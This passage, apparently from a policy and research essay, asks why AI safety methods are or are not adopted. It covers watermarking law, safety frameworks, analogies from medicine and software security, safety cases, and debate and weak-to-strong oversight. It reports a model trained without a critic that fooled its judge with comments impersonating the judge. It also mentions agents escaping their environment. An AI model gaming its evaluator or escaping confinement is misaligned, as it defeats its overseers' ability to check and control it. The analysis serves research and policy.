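| Google | Marked text in Gemini from 2024 | Marks text in the Gemini app and website |
| Anthropic | No text watermark | Promised to mark text from new Claude models worldwide |
| OpenAI | Had a method but didn't release it | Announced a new watermark, textGrain, for users in the EU |
| Meta and Microsoft | No text-marking policy that Search Engine Journal could find | Still none that it could find in mid-August |

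OpenAI's change of course is the clearest sign that the law mattered. In August the company was still concentrating on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). In October it introduced textGrain in response to the AI Act, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*. OpenAI planned to mark the text of eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, while customers who build on its models could opt in anywhere in the world. It had the technology everywhere but made it the default only where the law applied. OpenAI says it wants to learn from the European launch, so it may extend the watermark later.

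In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic also gives the AI Act as its reason for watermarking text. The law will affect people outside Europe too. Anthropic will mark text for all its users because, as Every reports, it can't reliably limit the change to Europe.

Text watermarking may be unusually easy to require. Claude's version adds no tokens, delay or charge, according to InfoQ. Companies had also been fairly willing to label AI content before they had to. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al.) cites a study of voluntary promises in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models from theft. A law that required an expensive safeguard would probably meet more resistance.

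### A mark that few people can check

The companies have complied faster than the technology has improved. OpenAI set its detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. In tests on answers to psychology questions, it detected about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and about 95% of passages twice as long. Editing weakens the signal. Desmarais reports that replacing a tenth of the words reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter reduced it to 17%.

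These results support OpenAI's earlier technical doubts. A watermark can identify text copied straight from a chatbot, but it does little to stop someone who wants to hide where the text came from. A positive result also doesn't prove that the AI wrote the text. Axios notes that an essay may carry a watermark even if its writer only asked Claude to proofread it.

For now, OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector, partly because of these errors, so a teacher or journalist who receives a suspicious text can't use it. Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*). The law has brought the method into products,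 but so far the public has benefited little.

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Search Engine Journal explains that feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and what the Act calls the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

That wording probably doesn't oblige a developer to follow new research. A watermark that a competitor has run for two years might count as "generally acknowledged", but one described in a single promising paper does not. The wording can therefore help spread a practice between companies, but it does little for a method that no company has tried. Nobody will know exactly what it requires until regulators or courts apply it.

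### From a research proposal to a legal duty

Frontier safety frameworks moved from research to law within about two years. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under such a framework, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

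The first company safety policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. Stelling and colleagues name six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to publish a policy but had not.

The EU then turned the idea into a way of complying with the AI Act. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the code on marking, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. One provision, which METR quotes, requires them to define risk tiers that "are measurable" and to include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". A developer therefore can't list only dangers that its model already poses.

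California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) goes further in one respect, because it makes the company's own framework binding. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

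Both rules require a developer to decide what it considers dangerous and how it will respond, but the provisions quoted here don't name the tests or safeguards it should use. This probably helps explain why frameworks spread so quickly, since a company could adopt one without retraining a model or slowing a product, and could write most of the commitments itself.

By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, which were the easiest parts to accept. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven describe how testers will try to bring out a model's full abilities.

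### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, because a count of features can't show how good the commitments are. Each criterion was scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

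Scores differ widely between areas, which the overall figures don't show: the median is 18%, and a company could reach 54% by copying the best commitments of its peers. To illustrate how the 54% works, suppose one company scores 90% for its risk committee and 0% for internal audit, while another scores 0% and 50%. With equal weights they average 45% and 25%, but a company that copied the better practice in each area would score 70%.

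| Area | Median score | Best commitments among peers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The main problem in governance seems to be adoption. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit, although at least one company had made a substantial commitment on each. A law could reasonably require these practices now.

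Good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, and no company reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check. The EU's demand for measurable tiers will therefore be hard to meet well. A developer can choose something easy to count, such as a score on a biology test, without knowing how that score relates to the chance of an attack.

But low scores everywhere can also mean that every company has neglected the same thing. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Researchers have published methods for such searches, and in an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for new risks, so at least part of the problem here is adoption.

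The scores measure documents rather than conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where it would normally report them. A company with good private practices but a short framework could score too low. The paper discloses that the scorers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

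### Who can enforce the rules?

Until August 2026 the EU could do little to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Since then the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel could be important for adoption if it tells the office about safety methods, because a regulator has to know a method exists before it can ask why a company ignored it.

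US rules come mainly from the states. New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California has added laws on auditing to SB 53. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, but compliance is voluntary.

Auditing could do more than another publication requirement because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an auditor can verify what a company does. OpenAI's embedded assessors may do some of this checking, but they work under agreements with the company.

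### Box-ticking, frozen methods and retreat

An audit can also become a formality. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's framework promised a roughly annual outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff ran every promised test without checking whether the tests would detect a dangerous model. A checklist can miss weak governance too, since METR counts an accountability section for all twelve companies, while the median governance score from Stelling and colleagues is 20%.

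Another objection is that rules can preserve weak methods. A company that follows the marking code can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, a company that uses a different approach has to prove that the approach is adequate, and several national authorities may each assess it separately. A cautious legal department will usually choose the code's measure, even if an engineer has found something better.

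The code's exemption for free-form text shorter than 200 tokens illustrates the risk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that her group discussed the threshold with major providers. If somebody invents a watermark that works well on 100 tokens, developers will have little legal reason to use it until the code changes.

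So far the marking rules seem to have encouraged development as well as compliance. In March 2026, AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* objected that the draft code demanded marking technology that didn't exist at scale. It was right about the full system of watermarks and secured metadata but too pessimistic about text, for which Google already had a working watermark. Seven months later, OpenAI produced a new one that it considers better than Google's. The code allowed this because it requires a watermark without prescribing a particular algorithm.

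Companies can also respond to pressure by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues contrast its lengthy explanation with quieter changes at other companies. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and added a provision letting it consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released.

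SB 53 may unintentionally encourage such changes, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework is safer with a vague framework than a precise one. All three revisions have other possible explanations, including competition and a sincere belief that the old commitments were unwise. A law that holds companies to their own promises needs a minimum standard for those promises, because otherwise the most careful company takes on the most legal risk.

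The EU's safety code provides part of that minimum, and the AI Office has begun to interpret the code. In July 2026 the Office discussed clauses that would let a developer release an unsafe model because a competitor had done so. According to Uuk, the Office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. The Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and it will have to decide what counts as exceptional when a developer first relies on such a clause.

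## How have medicine, engineering and security research dealt with the same gap?

Most laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to measure their effect. Researchers in medicine, computer security and safety engineering have had decades to study why good research goes unused, and some have followed particular findings or tools until they succeeded or disappeared. Their results help distinguish the obstacles that any field should expect from those specific to AI.

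### From laboratory to clinic

Even highly promising medical research rarely reaches patients. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major basic science journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) reports how far each technology had got by October 2002.

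| Stage reached | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Clear promise in a leading journal | 101 |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensively used | 1 |

Most of the losses came early, with 74 of the technologies never reaching a published randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the new treatment. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one favourable result. A technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Some of the 74 may have been dropped for good reason, so these numbers don't measure how much useful medicine was lost.

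Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of clinical testing. When an article had an author who worked for a company, testing came about eight times as fast (uncertainty range three to 19). Companies may have supplied money and skills that universities lacked, or they may have joined the projects that already looked most likely to succeed. The same doubt applies to inoculation prompting and the Gemini probes, which had supporters inside the companies that adopted them.

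### What does "17 years" measure?

People often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and traced the figure to three sources that had measured different things:

- One added together estimates for separate stages, from original research to use in practice.
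- Another traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The time varied from 13 to 21 years, and three of the five advances took 17.
- A third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

The first figure depends heavily on how the stages are added up. One stage took between 6 and 13 years, and allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues suggest that the three figures may agree partly because records and memories rarely go back far enough to measure longer delays.

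An average also hides cases that call for opposite remedies, faster adoption in some and more caution in others. Clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation for heart attacks six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Meanwhile, doctors spent 25 years giving heart attack patients another drug, lidocaine, as a precaution without evidence that it worked.

Delays do reduce the return on research. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British heart research produced health benefits worth 9% of the investment per year, assuming a delay of 17 years. The return rose to 13% with a delay of 10 years and fell to 6% with a delay of 25 years. But part of any delay is time spent finding out whether a treatment is safe and effective. AI safeguards need testing too, since a developer that had quickly adopted most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested would have gained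 little protection.

Urgency can shorten the time between research and its use. In 2020 the editorial *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discussed why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, using methods it already had.

### Two gaps in medical research

Sung and colleagues (2003) described two blockages on the path from laboratory to patient, one between basic research and studies in people, and another between those studies and routine care. The causes they listed included a lack of funding, a shortage of qualified investigators, regulatory burden, incompatible databases and career disincentives. Only one of the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed measured the full delay until research was used in practice, so researchers knew least about this last step, which matters most to patients.

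Implementation research studies the second gap. Suppose a drug prevents blood clots after surgery, but a third of the patients who should get it don't. Researchers might interview staff and find that surgeons and ward doctors each expect the other to prescribe it. They could then add a reminder to the prescribing software on half the wards and compare how many patients get the drug there and on the other wards. They already know the drug works, so they measure its use.

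AI safety has two similar gaps. A method first has to work on a frontier model, and then a company has to make it part of regular training, testing or deployment. Universities can run clinical trials at their own hospitals, but they can't try a training method on a frontier model unless its developer lets them. Outside researchers therefore often get stuck at the first gap. On the second, there seems to be almost no public research comparing ways to get developers to use a safety method that is known to work.

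The medical timescales don't apply to AI safety. A drug discovered 17 years ago still acts on the same human body, but engineers may have to retrain an activation probe for every new model. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that rapid development makes it hard even to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

Licensing is another difference between medicine and AI. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product works before selling it, which gives it a reason to pay for trials. A frontier developer needs no such licence, so a safety researcher with a promising result can't count on anyone having to test it. Licensing also creates public records. Without them, anyone who repeated the 2003 study with 101 AI safety papers could count citations and mentions in system cards, but would have to ask the companies which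 methods they use.

The study's design is still worth copying because it started from a list of promising findings and then looked for their results, rather than studying only the successes. A funder could do the same with each year's AI safety papers if a few developers agreed to report, even confidentially, which ones they had tried and why they stopped.

### Memory protection and the 10% limit

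Programs written in C or C++ can write data to memory without checking that it fits. If a program reserves space for a 20-letter name and an attacker sends 200 letters, the excess may overwrite the address of the next instruction the program will run. The attacker can then take control of the program.

By 2013 the problem was more than 30 years old, and researchers had proposed many defences. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared the main ones in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013) and examined why companies used so few. They found that defences that slow programs by more than about 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, though some people in the industry put the limit at 5%.

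| Defence | What it does | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | Deployed in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cookies | Detect some overwriting of return addresses | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses to compare | 5% | 12% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Allows jumps only to approved parts of the program | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | Checks every use of memory through a pointer | 116% | 300% | No |

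The software industry adopted stack cookies, which place a secret value next to the return address and check that it hasn't changed. They detect only some attacks, but they barely slow programs down and work with existing software. The industry did not adopt SoftBound with CETS, a stronger defence that would more than double a program's running time. Its designers formally proved that it would stop every kind of memory corruption if every part of a program used it.

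The 10% limit may be too generous, since none of the compared defences that slowed programs by an average of 5% or more was in use. The figures are rough, because most came from the defences' own developers, who ran different programs on different machines. But a slowdown of about 10% was clearly too much for most Linux distributions. They randomised the location of shared libraries in memory but left the main program at a fixed address, because randomising that address as well slowed 32-bit machines by about that much.

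Low overhead wasn't enough to get a defence adopted. Most programs rely on libraries that somebody else wrote, and a defence that can't handle an unmodified library may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and crash the program. Szekeres and colleagues say that PointGuard, which encrypts the memory addresses a program stores, failed to spread mainly because of incompatibility. Most industry experts also considered it impractical to ask programmers to change their source code. Processor features could sometimes eliminate the slowdown. For example, processors can mark data so that it never runs as a program, and this protection came into general use. A later survey, *Memory Integrity Techniques for Memory Unsafe Languages*, still found that only a few defences had reached production, especially because of their effect on performance.

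AI developers have accepted overheads above 10%, both for the first Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's internal monitoring. A person notices when a program runs at half speed on their own computer, whereas an AI developer can buy more chips and hide most of the delay. A 10% threshold is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers will adopt, but the order of adoption looks similar to that in software security. Developers have adopted probes and filters that catch most attacks with little computation, but not certified defences, which offer stronger guarantees and need far more computation.

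Security research also shows that widely adopted defences can be inadequate. Szekeres and colleagues found that real attacks could defeat all the protections in use, which had become popular because they slowed programs down very little.

Security resembles AI more closely than medicine does in having few adopters. Medical researchers have to persuade thousands of doctors to use a new treatment, but the few organisations that produce operating systems and compilers can protect a huge number of programs by changing a default setting. A safety researcher who convinces one frontier developer may likewise reach hundreds of millions of users, but has only a few others to try if that developer isn't convinced.

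### Infer: the same analysis at a different moment

An accurate tool can still fail because its results arrive at the wrong time. Facebook's static analyser, Infer, looks for faults in programs without running them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how Infer's developers first ran it every night on the company's whole Android codebase. They picked 20 to 30 of the problems it found and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none of them, although Infer's developers thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

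The developers then ran Infer on each change when a programmer submitted it for review, and Infer posted its findings alongside human reviewers' comments. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the problems, although the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed.

To deal with a report of a problem in old code, Facebook's programmers had to put aside their current work and remember how the old code functioned. When a report came during the review of a new change, they were already thinking about the code in question. A comment on a new change also usually reaches the person who caused the problem, while whoever wrote the old code may have left the company.

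This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered faults already in the code, while the review comments covered new ones, and programmers may see less need to fix an old fault that has done no visible harm. The first trial was also small. Still, the change was very large and it lasted, since Infer has led to more than 100,000 fixes.

Infer's developers also gave up a mathematical guarantee to meet a deadline. They were working on a tool to prove that a program has no data races, which can occur when two parts of the program use the same data at the same time. They had planned to launch it in a year. Then engineers who were about to rebuild part of the Android app asked for help sooner, so the developers gave them a simpler tool that finds races without proving that none remain. The engineers cared more about speed and useful reports than a proof.

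Infer grew out of university research that led to a start-up. Facebook bought the start-up in 2013, bringing in both the tool and the people who understood it. According to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, Facebook's engineers optimised Infer, but its core still closely follows the academic work. Production therefore doesn't always require a simpler method. The example also supports the case for hiring researchers, though companies can't bring in every good method by buying a start-up.

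The lesson about timing should apply to AI with little change. If the post-training team is still choosing its data when a test shows that the model deceives users, the team can change the data. If the same result arrives three days before launch, the developer can only delay the launch or describe the problem in the system card. Outside testers have often worked at that late stage. But earlier testing helps less when nobody knows how to fix the problem, and a tendency to deceive is much harder to fix than an ordinary programming fault.

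Facebook's choice of measurement is also worth copying. Its developers found it too laborious to establish the true rate of false alarms in code that changes constantly, so they paid more attention to how many reports led somebody to act. A group that publishes AI safety tests could likewise ask developers whether they acted on each failure it reports.

### How seL4 found its users

Infer succeeded by offering less than a proof, whereas seL4 found customers who needed one. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein and colleagues (2009) produced a computer-checked proof that seL4's C code behaves as specified.

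The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, while its proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for a kernel of 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144.

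Unlike SoftBound, seL4 doesn't slow programs down to provide its guarantee. An optimised version passed a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned rival, although the proof didn't yet cover that optimisation. The recurring work came from verifying changes. One small new feature took a day to build and less than a week to verify. A large set of features, including interrupts, took several months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

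The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system for air traffic controllers and several defence projects. In one demonstration, professional hackers who were given access to the camera software of an unmanned helicopter couldn't interfere with its flight. The foundation exists to promote seL4, so its list shows where people use the kernel but not how often others considered it and chose something else. Many might do so because the kernel leaves out functions that most products need, and proving that the added software is correct can be prohibitively expensive, according to *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a paper on military vehicles. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) also discusses practical challenges that remain 17 years after the proof.

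A frontier model is too large and too hard to specify for formal verification, and its developer replaces it within months. The software that confines an AI agent is a much better candidate. It can be small and stay the same while the models change, and engineers can specify a property such as "the agent can't reach the network". OpenAI's agents escaped in July by combining unknown weaknesses in their environment, which is the kind of fault that verification is good at finding. But a proof covers only the verified component, and seL4's also assumes that the hardware works correctly.

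### Safety cases move to AI

Some industries deal with the gap by requiring a company to make a safety case rather than use prescribed methods. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe in a particular setting. For example, an AI developer might claim its model won't help a novice make a nerve agent. It could argue that the training data left out the key knowledge, and that a classifier would stop the model from passing on anything it found online. The evidence would include checks of the data filter, test attacks on the classifier and monitoring records.

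Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to industries such as car-making and health care (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The AI industry took up the idea quickly. In 2024, researchers proposed safety cases for frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI introduced them after the Hugging Face attack.

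Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries but left out much of the practice. In those industries, engineers begin a safety case during development and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly focus on the decision to deploy a finished model and rely heavily on tests that found no danger. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one published AI safety case for presenting evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without arguing how the evidence supports it.

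The criticism seems largely right, and the problem it describes affects which research findings developers use. Data filtering and readable chains of thought depend on decisions made before or during training. A company that starts its safety case a month before launch can report those decisions but not change them, while one that starts earlier has a reason to ask what the research recommends.

AI developers have a partial defence. An AI safety case has to rely more on tests, because nobody can yet calculate how a new dataset will affect a model's honesty in the way that engineers can often calculate how a thicker part will affect an engine. Feakins and colleagues also specialise in the older kind of safety case, and they examined published proposals, not companies' internal documents, which may be better or worse.

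Safety cases can go wrong even in safety engineering, where they originated, and engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written merely to justify a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, whose monitorability proposal reached OpenAI's leaders, has objected that safety cases could harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development.

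Who reviews a safety case matters as much as its format. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse to let a reactor run, whereas a frontier developer usually writes and judges its own case, and loses money if it finds the case inadequate. An AI safety case is more likely to bring neglected research into use if an outside reviewer can ask why the developer left out a known method and reject the case if the answer is poor.

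## Should research on future superhuman systems be judged by present adoption?

One possible explanation for a developer leaving out a known method is that its inventors designed it for AI systems that don't exist yet. Much of the research on such systems concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can no longer check without help. A method of this kind may have no users because it is early or because it is useless, and counting users doesn't show which.

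### The argument for judging by adoption

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Research gets no correction unless it has contact with real systems.
- Frontier models are the nearest thing we have to future systems.
- So if the developers of frontier models don't use a piece of research, it is probably misdirected.

Many safety researchers accept that they need to work with real systems. Christiano defended his work on human feedback partly because building something lets researchers see real failures. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observed that most earlier alignment research either studied the problem of superhuman AI only in theory and toy examples, or studied people supervising current models and so didn't address it. But an experiment on a capable model can correct an idea even if no developer adopts it. The need to work with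 real systems is therefore a good reason to run such experiments, but a weaker reason to judge research by how many developers use it.

Frontier models are probably the best available stand-in for future ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) suggest that developers may reach human-level AI and beyond by having each generation of models judge the training of the next. If so, experiments with current models would closely resemble later practice. Burns and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models or whether those models will learn the way current ones do.

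The weakest part of the argument for judging research by present adoption is its conclusion that unused research doesn't work. According to Redwood Research's essay, company staff complain about impractical suggestions, which comes close to drawing this conclusion. But the conclusion assumes that developers use whatever works, and OpenAI held back a working text watermark for years.

### The argument against

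Opponents of the adoption test can argue that some problems arise only when people can't check a model's work. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters couldn't tell whether the code was safe to run, so training on their ratings would reward code that merely looked right. A developer whose engineers can still review the code has less need for a remedy. That need will probably grow gradually, though, because reviewers start missing some problems long before they become unable to catch any.

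Another premise is that companies' incentives favour present problems, which is in line with Delaney and colleagues' assessment of debate. Such incentives explain a lack of use better than a lack of research, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all paid for work on scalable oversight. Governments fund some of it too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, came from a team that had government funding and worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

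Finally, methods must exist before anyone needs them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that a developer needs the method before training a model, because the model's behaviour and incentives are difficult to fix afterwards. The history of their proposal supports this, since eight years passed before Kenton and colleagues reported what they call the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking.

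Early work can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench ineffective measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society vulnerable. People who fund research on future systems face much the same choice.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a game for training AI on questions that people can't judge directly:

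1. Two AI agents see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most useful true information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge can settle the question on that one point without comparing every destination. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

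A mathematical example shows how much a weak judge could check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so her opponent Bob points to it and Alice has to divide that half. After 30 divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could settle a very large class of problems in front of a judge who can do only quick calculations.

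In practice, a debater might give an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw, and theorists are still changing the rules of debate to deal with this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol, but its guarantee covers only problems that are "sufficiently stable", roughly those where small errors along the way don't change the answer.

In the first experiment, agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and each argued by revealing a few of the image's pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

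Experiments with language models came later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, without hiding any text from the judges.

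| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Part of the improvement in the story experiment came from judges learning what the stories said. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, AI judges reached 54% accuracy and people 78%, though both did better with debate. Judges also became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when single advisers were, as expected if Irving and colleagues' claim is right.

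Debate's advantage is less reliable when debaters have no text hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat a single adviser randomly assigned a side, but gave mixed results against judges who answered alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people chose between two statements, so their score of 58% was only a little better than guessing. They had started below 50% because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the results give little reason to expect debate to help AI judges in general.

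Those experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged the solution eight times. If six of the eight judgements favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

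Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated it. This happened in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two, and it avoided the later decline in accuracy that occurred without a critic.

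The researchers also had to limit how much the critic could write, because the judge favoured long criticisms and the critic won almost every argument without a limit. Training took more steps and was harder to manage. Google DeepMind presents this as an encouraging early result and doesn't claim to have trained a released model this way.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied superhuman AI by analogy. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

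1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its performance.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the difference the larger model made up:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

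If the small model scores 60%, the larger model trained on its answers scores 75%, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers scores 80%, then training on the small model's answers recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. The larger model can outperform the small one because it may have already learned to do the task in pretraining, so the small model's answers only have to bring out that ability.

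On language tests, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also favored its own confident answers over the supervisor's. But on the task closest to OpenAI's real work, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

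"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives reasons why superhuman AI could be harder to supervise. A future model may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little practice imitating small models. GPT-4's pretraining data also included a great deal of competent human work, while there may be no such examples of superhuman skill.

Later studies found further limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. The method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) helped more when the two models were close in size. Both findings are discouraging for people who will have to supervise far more capable AI on unfamiliar tasks.

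Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had found a way to recover 97% of the gap between two small open models, compared with 23% for methods tuned by people. The team then used Anthropic's production training infrastructure to try one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 which answers it preferred was too simple. This trial is the best evidence here that testing on production systems corrects research, and Anthropic didn't have to adopt anything to run it.

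In August 2026 Anthropic had better results from a related approach, in which the weaker model designs the training instead of labelling examples. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. The company says such training could become practical soon, which suggests that it isn't yet normal practice there.

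### Has the future arrived for some of this work?

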